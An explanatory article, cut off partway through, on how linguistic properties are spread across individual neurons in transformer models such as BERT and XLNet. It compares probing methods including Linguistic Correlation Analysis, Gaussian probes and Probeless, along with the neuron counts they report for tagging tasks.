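# Which Linguistic Properties Concentrate in Few Transformer Neurons and Which Spread Across Many

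## What does it mean for a property to sit in few neurons or many?

A language model turns every word of its input into long lists of numbers. These lists carry information about grammar and meaning, such as whether the word is a noun, names a person or acts as the subject of its sentence. Since about 2018, researchers in natural language processing have studied how this information is distributed among the numbers. A few numbers might be enough to tell a noun from a verb, or it might take hundreds together. Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, and especially from BERT, which Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in words missing from a text.

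The best-known result comes from Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), who found in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* that a few per cent of these numbers, which they call neurons, are enough to predict properties of the word itself. Properties of sentence structure take roughly two to four times as many. How much this result implies depends on how we define "neuron" and "concentrated in few neurons".

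### Words, layers and neurons

A transformer cuts its text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of rarer words, and looks up a starting vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. A stack of blocks then revises the vectors, one block after another. Each block has two parts. Attention mixes into a token's vector some information from the vectors of other tokens. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, also known as the feed-forward block, then transforms each token's vector separately. For models that process text from left to right, *From Directions to Cones* (2025) writes the step from layer $l$ to layer $l+1$, for the token at position $i$, as

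$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} = \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(\mathbf{x}_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad \mathbf{x}_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)}).$$

BERT differs in that its attention draws on words on both sides and it rescales the vector after each addition. It still gives every word one vector per layer, all of the same length, and from the first block onwards each vector depends on the surrounding words as well as the word itself.

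BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions, has 12 blocks, and each vector holds 768 numbers. Counting the starting vectors as layer 0, it has 13 layers, so each word has 13 × 768 = 9,984 numbers, the total given in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020). Most studies that count neurons for linguistic properties treat each such position as a neuron. In a footnote, Durrani and colleagues (2020) define a neuron as "one dimension in a high-dimensional representation", however complex the operation that produced it. They join the vectors from all layers into one long list. When the model splits a word into pieces, the last piece represents the word.

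A neuron in this sense has a value, its activation, for every word in a text, and sometimes these values follow a pattern that a person can name. *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models* (Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad, 2023) lists the words that most activate certain neurons. For neuron 624 in layer 9 of RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, these are *supplied*, *deposited*, *supervised*, *paled* and *summoned*, all past-tense verbs. But the 9,984 neurons of BERT-base are far from independent, because each block adds to the vector it receives. A given position in layer 9 therefore starts from the value at the same position in layer 8.

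Many newer studies use "neuron" for a different object, a hidden unit inside the MLP. Leaving out constant terms, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) writes the output of an MLP as a sum over such units:

$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_i \sigma(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i)\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the incoming vector, $\mathbf{k}_i$ a learned pattern, $\sigma$ a nonlinear function and $\mathbf{v}_i$ a second learned vector. The better the input matches the pattern, the more of $\mathbf{v}_i$ the unit adds to the word's vector. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) also uses "neuron" in this sense. BERT-base has 3,072 of these units in each block, or 36,864 in total, and none of them is among the 9,984. An MLP neuron makes one contribution to the vector, always along the same direction, whereas a layer-output neuron is one coordinate of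 the sum of contributions from every earlier part of the network.

Percentages from the two kinds of study therefore cannot be compared directly. For instance, *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* (2025) looks for MLP neurons whose activity follows the rhythm of phrases and sentences in the input. The highest proportion of such neurons was 11% in Llama 2 and 4.5% in Llama 3.1. These figures resemble the shares that studies of BERT report for grammatical tasks, but the units are different and were identified by a different test. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, a survey by Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), uses "neuron" more loosely to mean any single dimension of any component's output, including any of the 64 dimensions of one attention head.

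### One sentence, six kinds of label

To say that neurons carry a linguistic property, researchers need text in which every word is already labeled for that property. In their 2023 article, Durrani and colleagues illustrate their six tasks with the sentence *Musharraf meets Vajpayee in the city of Islamabad*. The table gives their labels, with the less readable codes replaced by words.

| Word | Suffix | Part of speech | Semantic tag | Chunk | CCG category | Dependency relation |
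|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musharraf | – | proper noun | person | B-NP | `NP` | subject of *meets* |
| meets | -s | verb, third person singular present | event, present tense | B-VP | `((S[dcl]\NP)/PP)/NP` | none (head of the sentence) |
| Vajpayee | – | proper noun | person | B-NP | `NP` | object of *meets* |
| in | – | preposition | relation | B-PP | `PP/NP` | case marker of *city* |
| the | – | determiner | definite | B-NP | `NP/N` | determiner of *city* |
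| city | – | noun | relation | I-NP | `N` | oblique modifier of *meets* |
| of | – | preposition | relation | B-PP | `(NP\NP)/NP` | case marker of *Islamabad* |
| Islamabad | – | proper noun | place | B-NP | `NP` | nominal modifier of *city* |

Semantic tagging gives each word a meaning class, such as person, place or event. (The tag "relation" on *city* is probably an error in the published table, since the tag set has a class for ordinary concepts.) Chunking marks short phrases. B-NP marks the first word of a noun phrase and I-NP marks each later word, while VP and PP stand for verb and prepositional phrases.

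CCG supertagging assigns each word a category from combinatory categorial grammar (CCG) that describes how the word combines with its neighbours. A forward slash means that the word needs something to its right, and a backslash means that it needs something to its left. According to its category, *meets* first takes a noun phrase on its right (*Vajpayee*), then a prepositional phrase on its right (*in the city of Islamabad*), then a noun phrase on its left (*Musharraf*), to form a declarative sentence. Assigning such a category to every word is most of the work of parsing. Dependency labelling names the relation between a word and the word it depends on. For this task, Durrani and colleagues supply the vectors of both words, so the classifier has twice the usual input and does not have to identify which two words are related.

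The tasks differ in how much of the sentence one must know. The suffix of *meets* is visible in the word itself. The word also nearly determines its part of speech, although *meets* can be a plural noun, as in athletics. Its CCG category depends on words that come several positions later. Semantic tagging, despite its name, depends mostly on the word itself. *Islamabad*, for example, is a place in almost any sentence. Durrani and colleagues therefore classed semantic tagging as a lexical task in 2020, along with part-of-speech tagging.

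### Probes

Researchers usually use a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations. They run the trained model on labelled text, leaving the model unchanged, and record the vector for each word. They then train the classifier to predict each word's label from its vector, and test it on text it was not trained on. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to 2015 studies of word vectors. Researchers soon applied it to translation systems, where nobody had programmed in any grammar they might contain.

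The neuron studies use linear probes. If $\mathbf{z}$ is the vector for a word, with 9,984 entries in BERT-base, the probe learns one weight per neuron for every label $t$ and computes

$$P(t \mid \text{word}) = \frac{\exp(\boldsymbol\theta_t\cdot\mathbf{z})}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\boldsymbol\theta_{t'}\cdot\mathbf{z})}.$$

A large weight, positive or negative, means that the neuron's value substantially affects the prediction, so researchers can rank neurons by the size of their weights in the trained probe.

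A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018), which introduced this way of ranking neurons, reports 93.5% accuracy on English parts of speech for a probe on a translation model. Giving each known word its most frequent tag, without a neural network, scored 91.6%. The gap was wider for semantic tags, at 90.1% against 84.2%. Belinkov adds that probes extract a fair amount of information even from networks with random weights, and that a probe may memorise which words go with which labels. Selectivity checks for such memorising by subtracting a probe's accuracy on random labels assigned to word types from its accuracy on the real labels.

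A more important limitation for locating a property is that a successful probe shows only that the information can be extracted, not whether the model uses it. Researchers train the probe separately from the model, and the model's own predictions play no part in that training.

### From translation systems to BERT

Psychologists and neuroscientists had long argued over whether a mental representation is local, with one unit per concept, or distributed over many units. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, examined this question in translation systems built on recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word while updating an internal state. They trained several systems independently and ranked neurons by how closely their activity matched that of a neuron in another system, a method that needs no linguistic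 labels. In an English–Spanish system, setting the top 50 of 500 neurons to zero lowered BLEU, the standard score for overlap with human translations, by 15 to 20 points, compared with two or three points for the bottom 50.

Dalvi and colleagues, an overlapping team from MIT and the Qatar Computing Research Institute, added the supervised half. They trained probes on the activations of recurrent translation and language models to identify which neurons the probes relied on for each label. In 2020 much the same group extended the method to pretrained models. Durrani and colleagues applied it to BERT, XLNet (a transformer of the same size with a different training objective), ELMo, and ELMo's transformer version, T-ELMo, while Dalvi and colleagues measured how much the neurons of BERT and XLNet duplicate one another. The 2023 article added RoBERTa and multilingual models. The central counts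 therefore come largely from one group of collaborators and one family of methods, which is a reason to want support from other groups and methods.

In the abstract of their 2020 paper, Durrani and colleagues report that lower-level tasks such as morphology (the forms of words) are found in fewer neurons than the higher-level task of predicting syntax. Their counts do not support the common summary that semantic properties need many neurons too. That summary presumably extends the pattern up the hierarchy that Sajjad and colleagues describe in their survey, with word forms at the bottom, syntax above them and meaning at the top. In three of the four models Durrani and colleagues tested, semantic tagging took no more neurons than part-of-speech tagging; the exception was T-ELMo. However, semantic tagging cannot show how many neurons semantics in general needs, because a word's meaning class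 is a small part of what a sentence means.

### Four things "concentrated" can mean

The number of neurons a probe needs to detect a property can't by itself establish that the property is stored in one place. Suppose 500 neurons in a model all took the value 1 on verbs and 0 on every other word. A probe would need only one of them to pick out the verbs, so by this count the property would be as concentrated as possible. But any of the other 499 would work just as well, and setting the chosen neuron to zero inside the model might change nothing.

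The counts measure whether a small set of neurons is sufficient to predict the property. Researchers retrain a probe on only the top-ranked neurons and compare it with a probe trained on all of them. The minimal neuron set is the smallest one whose probe performs within a chosen margin of the full probe. These sets can be very small. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell ordinary sentences from ones damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They combined the neurons from all layers of current models such as Llama and Gemma, and a probe on 0.01% of the neurons, about ten, still worked well on a separate benchmark of grammatical contrasts.

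The claim that no other set of neurons would suffice is stronger, and testing it means retraining probes on neurons that the ranking did not choose. Wang and colleagues did this with random sets of equal size, averaging over 30 draws. The random sets also carried a good part of the signal, but the chosen neurons did better, and their lead grew as the sets shrank. When several different sets hold the same information, the encoding is redundant, and the phrase "the neurons for grammaticality" is misleading.

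A third reading is that the neurons are used only for this property. Testing this requires comparing the top-ranked neurons of different properties, or looking at everything a neuron responds to. Durrani and colleagues (2023) list an XLNet neuron for third-person singular verbs that is most active on *achieves*, *drops*, *steps* and *lapses*, but also on *installments*, a plural noun. Bau and colleagues had noticed the same thing in a translation system, where a tense neuron was weakly active on *videos* and *punishments*. Both neurons seem to respond partly to a final *s*. When Dalvi and colleagues compared labels, they found that some neurons ranked high for all forms of adjectives and others only for a specialised form such as the comparative.

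Finally, "concentrated" can mean that the model uses these neurons to produce its output. Even an accurate probe cannot show this. Testing it requires changing the neurons while the model runs and observing the output. This differs from zeroing them in the probe's input, though papers call both ablation. Bau and colleagues altered a single neuron in an English–Spanish system and turned past-tense translations into present-tense ones in 67% of cases. They changed grammatical gender in only 21% of cases, even with five neurons. Experiments on whole vectors have also had mixed results. Belinkov describes one in which using a probe to adjust a model's vectors improved its handling of subject–verb agreement, and another in which removing information that a probe could easily read did not always harm the model much. Durrani and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the question of whether pretrained transformers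 use individual neurons in this way "has been largely unanswered", including by their own work.

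## How do researchers count the neurons a property needs?

Most counts for BERT and related models come from a procedure that Dalvi and colleagues named Linguistic Correlation Analysis (LCA). Researchers train a linear probe on all the neurons at once and rank the neurons by the probe's weights. They then use the ranking to find the smallest set of neurons the property needs, and report the size of that set as the count.

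Researchers cannot compute the smallest number of neurons a property needs. A single layer of BERT-base has 768 neurons, which form $2^{768}$ possible subsets, and picking the best subset of a given size is NP-hard, which means nobody has found a fast method that always works. Every published count is therefore the size of a set that turned out to be enough, and a better search might find a smaller one.

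### Training the probe

The linear probe is a logistic regression. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(t_{w_i}\mid w_i) + \lambda_1\|\theta\|_1 + \lambda_2\|\theta\|_2^2$$

The first term is small when the probe gives a high probability to the correct label $t_{w_i}$ of each word $w_i$. The other two terms penalise large weights. The L1 penalty sums the absolute values of the weights, and the L2 penalty sums their squares. $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the L1 and L2 penalties, respectively.

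The L1 and L2 penalties distribute weight differently among correlated neurons. Suppose two neurons always have the same value, and the probe needs a total weight of 1 on the pair. The L2 penalty is 1 if all the weight is on one neuron, but only 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 if the weight is split evenly, so near-copies end up sharing it. The L1 penalty is 1 for every split. Real neurons are never exact copies, so under L1 a small advantage is enough for one neuron to get all the weight and the other to get none. If a hundred neurons carried nearly the same signal, a probe with an L2 penalty would have a hundred small weights, and a probe with an L1 penalty might have one large one. The same property in the same model would then look spread out under L2 and concentrated under L1.

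Dalvi and colleagues used both penalties together, a combination called the elastic net, because they expected networks to contain single specialised neurons as well as groups that work jointly. They chose the strengths by hand. On English parts of speech in a translation model, the probe scored 94.01% with no penalty. An L1 strength of 0.001 lowered the score to 82.80%, while the same L2 strength lowered it only to 93.71%. They settled on 0.00001 for both, which lowered the score by 0.6 points.

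Durrani and colleagues found this manual choice cumbersome and error-prone, and in 2020 they replaced it with an automatic search. For each pair of strengths they train a probe, rank the neurons and compute a score:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(A_{\text{top}} - A_{\text{bottom}}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(A_{\text{free}} - A_{\text{penalised}})$$

All four terms in brackets are accuracies. For $A_{\text{top}}$, they keep the top 20% of neurons in the probe's input and set the rest to zero, and for $A_{\text{bottom}}$ they keep the bottom 20%. $A_{\text{free}}$ is the probe's accuracy without penalties, and $A_{\text{penalised}}$ is its accuracy with the current pair of penalties. The two differences have equal weight, so one point of lost accuracy cancels one point of separation between top and bottom neurons. For parts of speech in BERT, accuracy was 90.16% with the top neurons and 16.86% with the bottom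 ones, a separation of 73.3 points.

This is a sensible test of a ranking, but it biases the neuron counts downward. A probe that relies on few neurons keeps its accuracy when the other 80% are set to zero, so the search tends to pick penalties that make the property look concentrated.

The selected regularization strengths also differ between tasks. For BERT they were 0.001 (L1) and 0.01 (L2) on parts of speech and semantic tags, but 0.00001 and 0.000001 on CCG supertags. The L1 penalty, which makes probes sparse, was thus a hundred times weaker on the most complex syntactic task. This is partly because the penalty sums over all the weights, and the CCG probe, with 1,272 labels instead of 44, has about 12.7 million weights instead of 440,000. Even so, comparing the two tasks means comparing probes under different pressure to be sparse. Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2023), in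 *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, ran a preliminary search and found that the linear probe is not very sensitive to the strengths unless they are extreme. That is somewhat reassuring, though it concerns how well the probe predicts, not how many neurons it needs.

### From weights to a ranking

For each label, LCA sorts the neurons by the absolute size of their weights and keeps the top ones until they account for a share $p$ of that label's total absolute weight. It then combines the neurons kept for all labels. LCA raises $p$ in steps from a very small share to 100%, adding each neuron to the end of the joint ranking when it first appears in any label's list.

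A toy example with six neurons and two labels shows how this works. The weights for each label add up to 10.

| Neuron | Weight for "noun" | Weight for "determiner" | Joins the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | at the first step |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0 | when $p$ passes 50% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0 | when $p$ passes 75% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | when $p$ passes 90% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | last |
| 6 | 0 | 9 | at the first step |

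Nouns need three neurons to reach 90% of the weight (5 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 9), and determiners need only neuron 6. The joint ranking is 1 and 6 (tied), 2, 3, 4, 5. Counts for individual labels come from this step. They describe how a probe's weight spreads over the neurons, and researchers don't retrain a probe for each label to check them.

Another way to merge the labels is to rank neurons by their average absolute weight over all labels, as Antverg and Belinkov (2021) did in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. In the toy example this gives 6, 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. Neuron 4, which matters slightly to both labels, moves ahead of neuron 3, which matters more but only to nouns. They reported better results with this ranking in early experiments. They also objected that the original algorithm takes equally many neurons from each label, however few of them matter. That objection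 doesn't fit the algorithm as Dalvi and colleagues published it, which in the example has taken three neurons for nouns and one for determiners by the 90% mark. It may fit the released code better.

In 2023, Durrani and colleagues tested a baseline that ranks neurons by weight magnitude. When they kept only the top 20% of neurons in BERT, part-of-speech accuracy was 67.89% with the baseline's ranking and 90.16% with LCA's. If this baseline is the same average that Antverg and Belinkov used, the two teams reached opposite conclusions, though on different data.

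### Growing the set

To turn the ranking into a count, Durrani and colleagues first record the accuracy of the probe that uses all neurons, which they call the oracle. They then train a new probe on the top 1% of neurons, another on the top 2%, and so on, until a probe's accuracy is within a threshold $\delta$ of the oracle. The neurons used by that last probe are the minimal neuron set.

For parts of speech in BERT, the oracle scores 96.04%, and a probe trained on 400 neurons, 4% of the total, scores 95.86%. This result depends on retraining the probe. When Durrani and colleagues kept five times as many neurons but used the original weights, they got the 90.16% mentioned above, because those weights were fitted to all 9,984 neurons. A new probe can fit its weights to the neurons it has.

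The count of 400 is for a threshold of 0.5 percentage points; at 2 points, 250 neurons are enough. The counts are also coarse, because each 1% step is about 100 neurons. In 2023 Durrani and colleagues used a threshold of 1 point and reported 5% of neurons for the same model and task, up from 4% in 2020. All else being equal, a looser threshold should never enlarge the set, so a difference of one percentage point between two counts means little.

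### Could the probe be memorising words?

Selectivity is the gap between a probe's accuracy on real labels and its accuracy on random ones, and it is meant to show how far the probe relies on memorised words. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised the measure in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each distinct word a random label, drawn in the same proportions as the real labels, and kept it fixed wherever the word occurs. If *the* is assigned "plural noun", for example, it has that label in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help with this control task, so a probe can solve it only by recognising each word and recalling its label.

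On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored about the same on parts of speech (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered part-of-speech accuracy. These results are a good reason to count neurons with linear probes, whose weights are also easy to read.

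Durrani and colleagues applied the check to BERT in 2020. On parts of speech, selectivity rose from 14.45 with all neurons to 31.68 with the 400 selected ones, because accuracy on the control task fell from about 82% to 64% while accuracy on the real task hardly changed. They took this as a sign that the selected neurons allow less memorising and that the selection works.

The first half of that conclusion is safe. But a probe on 400 neurons has 25 times fewer weights than the full probe, so it would probably memorise less whichever neurons it used. Crediting the ranking would require a comparison with the selectivity of 400 random neurons, and Durrani and colleagues give figures only for all neurons and the selected ones. Selectivity can also be unstable. For semantic tagging with all of BERT's neurons, they reported 5.77 in 2020 and 14.08 in 2023, although accuracy on the real task was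 practically identical.

Other researchers have questioned the control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that these tasks do not resemble language. The word *love* can be a noun or a verb in English, but a control task gives it the same label everywhere. The ideal solver is therefore a lookup table that guesses the most frequent label for unknown words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity gives the wrong result. A probe built on prompts scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on parts of speech. This gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion.

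The paper traces the conflict to the assumption that only the probe, not the vectors, can help solve a control task. Vectors that make the word easy to identify also make the control task easy. Hewitt and Liang suspected this when they compared two layers of ELMo. The second layer was slightly less accurate on parts of speech (96.6%) but more selective (31.4), perhaps because word identity is harder to read from it. The 400 BERT neurons may be more selective for the same reason.

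One alternative to selectivity, from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), is to measure how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. Labels that are harder to learn take more bits. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as the baseline for judging probe accuracy, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 by assigning random labels to positions in a chain of reasoning instead of to words.

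### The Gaussian probe

Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, doubted that weights are a good guide to importance. Weights depend on the penalties, the correlations between neurons, and the scale of each neuron's values. A neuron with values between 0 and 10 and a weight of 0.1 can shift the prediction as much as one with values between 0 and 1 and a weight of 1, but it ranks far lower by weight.

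They wanted to select neurons by how well a probe predicts with them. With an ordinary probe this takes too long. Choosing the first neuron means training 768 probes, one per neuron, choosing the second means training 767 more, and a set of 50 takes over 37,000. Their solution was a probe that they need to train only once. For each value $v$ of a property, such as past tense, it models the vectors of all words with that value as a multivariate Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with mean $\boldsymbol\mu_v$ and covariance $\boldsymbol\Sigma_v$. Bayes' rule then turns these clouds into a prediction. For any subset of neurons $C$,

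$$p(v\mid \mathbf{h}_C) = \frac{p(v)\,\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{h}_C\mid \boldsymbol\mu_{v,C},\boldsymbol\Sigma_{v,C})}{\sum_{v'} p(v')\,\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{h}_C\mid \boldsymbol\mu_{v',C},\boldsymbol\Sigma_{v',C})}$$

where $\mathbf{h}_C$ contains only the values of the neurons in $C$, and $p(v)$ is how often the value occurs.

The method works because a Gaussian stays Gaussian when some of its dimensions are dropped, and the means and covariances of the remaining dimensions do not change. The probe for neurons 3, 17 and 200 can therefore be built by copying three entries from the mean and a 3 × 3 block from the covariance. A linear probe would need retraining to find the best weights for those three neurons alone, because its original weights were trained together with those for the other 765.

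The search for neurons is greedy. It starts from an empty set, adds the neuron that most improves the probability of the correct labels on held-out text, and repeats until it has 50. The first neuron it picks is the best single neuron for this probe, but later picks depend on what is already in the set. The search can easily miss two neurons that are informative only in combination.

Counts from this method also mean something different from LCA counts. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues look for the point where further neurons add little, while LCA sets a threshold relative to the full probe. They also search one layer at a time, so their average of about 35 neurons per grammatical attribute in BERT is out of the 768 neurons in the last layer, not out of 9,984.

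The method's weakness is its assumption that neuron values follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that they probably don't. In fastText, an older set of word vectors, they found two dimensions that are informative about singular and plural in Portuguese but do not look jointly Gaussian, and the probe did not rank them highly. Their estimate of the information also fell after a certain number of neurons, although adding a neuron can never reduce the true information. They worked around this by reporting, for each set of neurons, the highest estimate for any smaller set within it.

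Stańczak and colleagues measured the size of this problem on random sets of BERT neurons. They scored a probe 1 if it predicted the property perfectly and 0 if it did no better than guessing from the frequency of each value. The Gaussian probe averaged −0.15 with 10 neurons, −1.20 with 50 and −61.70 with 250. Such negative scores come from assigning high probability to wrong values. The Gaussian probe was still often more accurate than the other probes, so it seems to have been right fairly often but far too confident when it was wrong.

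They instead train a linear probe while switching random subsets of neurons on and off, so that one set of weights works passably for any subset. This is more stable, but in a smaller comparison on six properties in six languages, it scored 0.21 with 50 random neurons, while probes trained separately for each set scored 0.36. Any probe trained to work for all subsets will understate what a small set contains. LCA avoids this by retraining at every step, so it should produce smaller counts from the same ranking.

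### Probeless

Antverg and Belinkov proposed a ranking that needs no probe at all, which they named Probeless. For each label $z$ they average the vectors of all words with that label to get $q(z)$, and then add up the differences between labels:

$$r = \sum_{z,z'}\lvert q(z) - q(z')\rvert$$

The result $r$ has one entry per neuron. If the property is tense, with the values past and present, each entry reflects the distance between the neuron's average activation on past-tense words and on present-tense words. Neurons with the largest entries rank first. This method requires only averaging and sorting, so it takes far less time than training a classifier.

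Probeless scores each neuron separately. If many neurons carry the same signal, they will rank high together, and the top 50 may all contain the same information. This makes the method useful for finding every neuron related to a property, but less useful for finding the smallest set that predicts it. Probeless also has a problem with scale, in the opposite direction from LCA. If a neuron's values were ten times larger, its Probeless score would be ten times higher, but a probe would need a weight only a tenth as large for the same effect.

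### Good probes with bad rankings

When researchers test a ranking by training a probe on its top neurons, the accuracy depends on the quality of both the ranking and the probe. Antverg and Belinkov pointed out that earlier studies had confounded the two, because each study used the same kind of probe to produce the ranking and to evaluate it.

To separate them, they paired each probe, linear and Gaussian, with seven rankings: those from LCA, the Gaussian method and Probeless, the reverse of each, and a random one. They tested all fourteen pairs on multilingual BERT, with up to 150 neurons, in 156 configurations of language, grammatical attribute and layer.

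In almost half of the configurations, every ranking beat the random one and the random one beat every reversed ranking, as one would hope. In the rest, a bad ranking with one probe beat a good ranking with the other. In some of these, beyond a certain number of neurons, the Gaussian probe did better with a random or even reversed ranking than the linear probe did with its own best neurons. In others, the Gaussian probe failed to model the data, occasionally scoring worse than always guessing the most common label, and the linear probe beat it with a random or reversed ranking.

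Part of the Gaussian probe's success seems to come from memorisation. Beyond a certain number of neurons, its selectivity was lower than the linear probe's in every configuration, whichever neuron ranking was used. It did exceptionally well in most of the part-of-speech configurations, where many of the words are pronouns, determiners and other closed-class words that a probe can memorise.

All three ranking methods do tend to place informative neurons higher. With the probe held constant, the original order usually beat a random order, which usually beat the reverse. No method was best throughout. The linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own for small sets of neurons, but better with its own for larger sets. Probeless usually did worse than both, although it did best when Antverg and Belinkov changed neurons inside the running model.

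For neuron counts, the confound matters most when comparing studies that use different methods. If a Gaussian study reports fewer neurons than an LCA study, the difference might come entirely from the methods rather than the models. Comparing two properties within LCA is safer, but the ranking could still be closer to optimal for one property than for the other. The property with the poorer ranking would then seem to need more neurons than it does.

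Durrani and colleagues (2023) give a partial answer. They ranked neurons by LCA and by Probeless, kept the same number from each ranking, and trained a linear probe on them. The table gives the accuracies in percent.

| Task | Neurons kept | BERT: LCA | BERT: Probeless | XLNet: LCA | XLNet: Probeless | RoBERTa: LCA | RoBERTa: Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 5% | 95.92 | 95.45 | 96.49 | 96.18 | 96.48 | 94.90 |
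| Semantic tagging | 5% | 92.18 | 90.87 | 92.72 | 91.35 | 92.96 | 89.99 |
| Chunking | 10% | 94.99 | 90.36 | 94.62 | 91.80 | 94.80 | 91.16 |

LCA scores higher in all nine comparisons, narrowly on parts of speech and by 2.8 to 4.6 points on chunking. Since the probe is the same throughout, the difference must come from the ranking, which is the kind of comparison Antverg and Belinkov had asked for. But both the probe and the one that produces LCA's ranking are linear, so testing both rankings with an unrelated classifier would have been a stronger reply. The table does show that LCA is better than the other method at finding small sets of neurons for a linear probe, which is what a minimal neuron set requires.

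### Do the methods pick the same neurons?

Researchers can also judge a ranking by whether other methods agree with it. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), a team that included three of LCA's creators, compared six methods on BERT, RoBERTa and the multilingual XLM-R. The methods were LCA, Probeless, the Gaussian method, linear probes with only an L1 penalty, linear probes with only an L2 penalty, and IoU, which measures the overlap between the words that strongly activate a neuron and the words that have the label.

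They began by showing that accuracy alone is a poor way to judge a neuron ranking. For single parts of speech in BERT, where guessing would be right half the time, probes averaged 81% accuracy on 30 random neurons from one layer and 92% on 100. The top 100 neurons from the four rankings gave 95 to 98%. With that many neurons, even a good ranking can score only slightly higher than a random selection.

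Agreement varied a lot between pairs of methods. Among the top 10 to 50 neurons for parts of speech in BERT, LCA and Probeless shared up to 66%, and LCA and the L1 probe up to 64%. A random selection shared less than 3% with any method. The overlap between LCA and Probeless is more impressive because LCA trains a classifier, while Probeless only compares averages. The abstract's statement that the methods share over 60% of their top neurons holds only for the pairs that agree most. The L2 probe shared at most 29% with any other method, probably because it spreads its weight over correlated neurons. The Gaussian method had no substantial overlap with any other method.

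The L2 ranking also gave the highest accuracy of the four in the first test, so the neurons that most methods selected were not the ones that gave a classifier the best results. Fan and colleagues treat agreement between methods as a signal that a ranking is correct, and name Probeless as the most consistent method. They concede that several similar methods could agree with each other and so rank above a better one, and three of their six are linear probes that differ only in their penalties. Redundancy between neurons weakens the signal further, because two methods can select different neurons and still both give a correct estimate of how many are enough.

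## Does syntax need more neurons than word-level properties?

In BERT and XLNet, chunking takes about two and a half times as many neurons as part-of-speech tagging, and the gap remains under most other ways of counting them. The evidence that CCG supertagging needs even more neurons is weaker than the published summary implies. Semantic tagging needs about as many as part-of-speech tagging. Telling grammatical sentences from corrupted ones, which is also a syntactic task, seems to need only about ten.

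### Counts by task

The table below combines three sets of neuron counts, all from LCA on models with 9,984 neurons. Durrani et al. (2020) allowed accuracy to fall 0.5 or 2 percentage points below that of the full probe, and Durrani et al. (2023) allowed 1 point. Dalvi et al.'s 2020 study of redundancy required sets to keep 97% of the full accuracy.

| Task | BERT, 0.5 points | XLNet, 0.5 points | BERT, 2 points | XLNet, 2 points | 1 point (2023) | BERT, 97% | XLNet, 97% |
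|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 250 | 250 | 5% | 290 | 280 |
| Semantic tagging | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 250 | 400 | 5% | 330 | 290 |
| Chunking | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) | 600 | 600 | 10% | 750 | 660 |
| CCG supertagging | 1,500 (15%) | 1,500 (15%) | 698 | 734 | 15% | 330 | 690 |
| Dependency labelling | – | – | – | – | 15% | – | – |

The 2023 figures for the first three tasks hold for BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa. The 2023 article also maps the neurons for suffixes but doesn't report how many a probe needs.

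Durrani and colleagues also tested two smaller models in 2020, again with the 0.5-point margin. In ELMo, which has 3,072 neurons, the probe needed 368 for part of speech, 307 for semantic tagging, 983 for chunking and 1,014 for CCG. In T-ELMo, which has 7,168, it needed 430, 716, 860 and 2,365 for the same tasks. In all four models, chunking took at least twice as many neurons as part of speech, and CCG took between 2.8 and 5.5 times as many. Part of speech took a similar number in each model, from 368 to 430, but that is 12% of ELMo's neurons and only 4% of BERT's. Percentages can therefore make a property look three times as spread out in a small model as in a large one, even when the probe needs about the same number of neurons in both.

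### Semantic tags

Neuron counts for semantic tagging are closer to those for part of speech than to those for chunking, which suggests that meaning doesn't need many neurons. At the 0.5-point margin, semantic tagging needs as many neurons as part of speech in BERT and XLNet, and fewer in ELMo. In the finer counts by Dalvi and colleagues, it needs slightly more than part of speech, by 40 neurons in BERT and 10 in XLNet.

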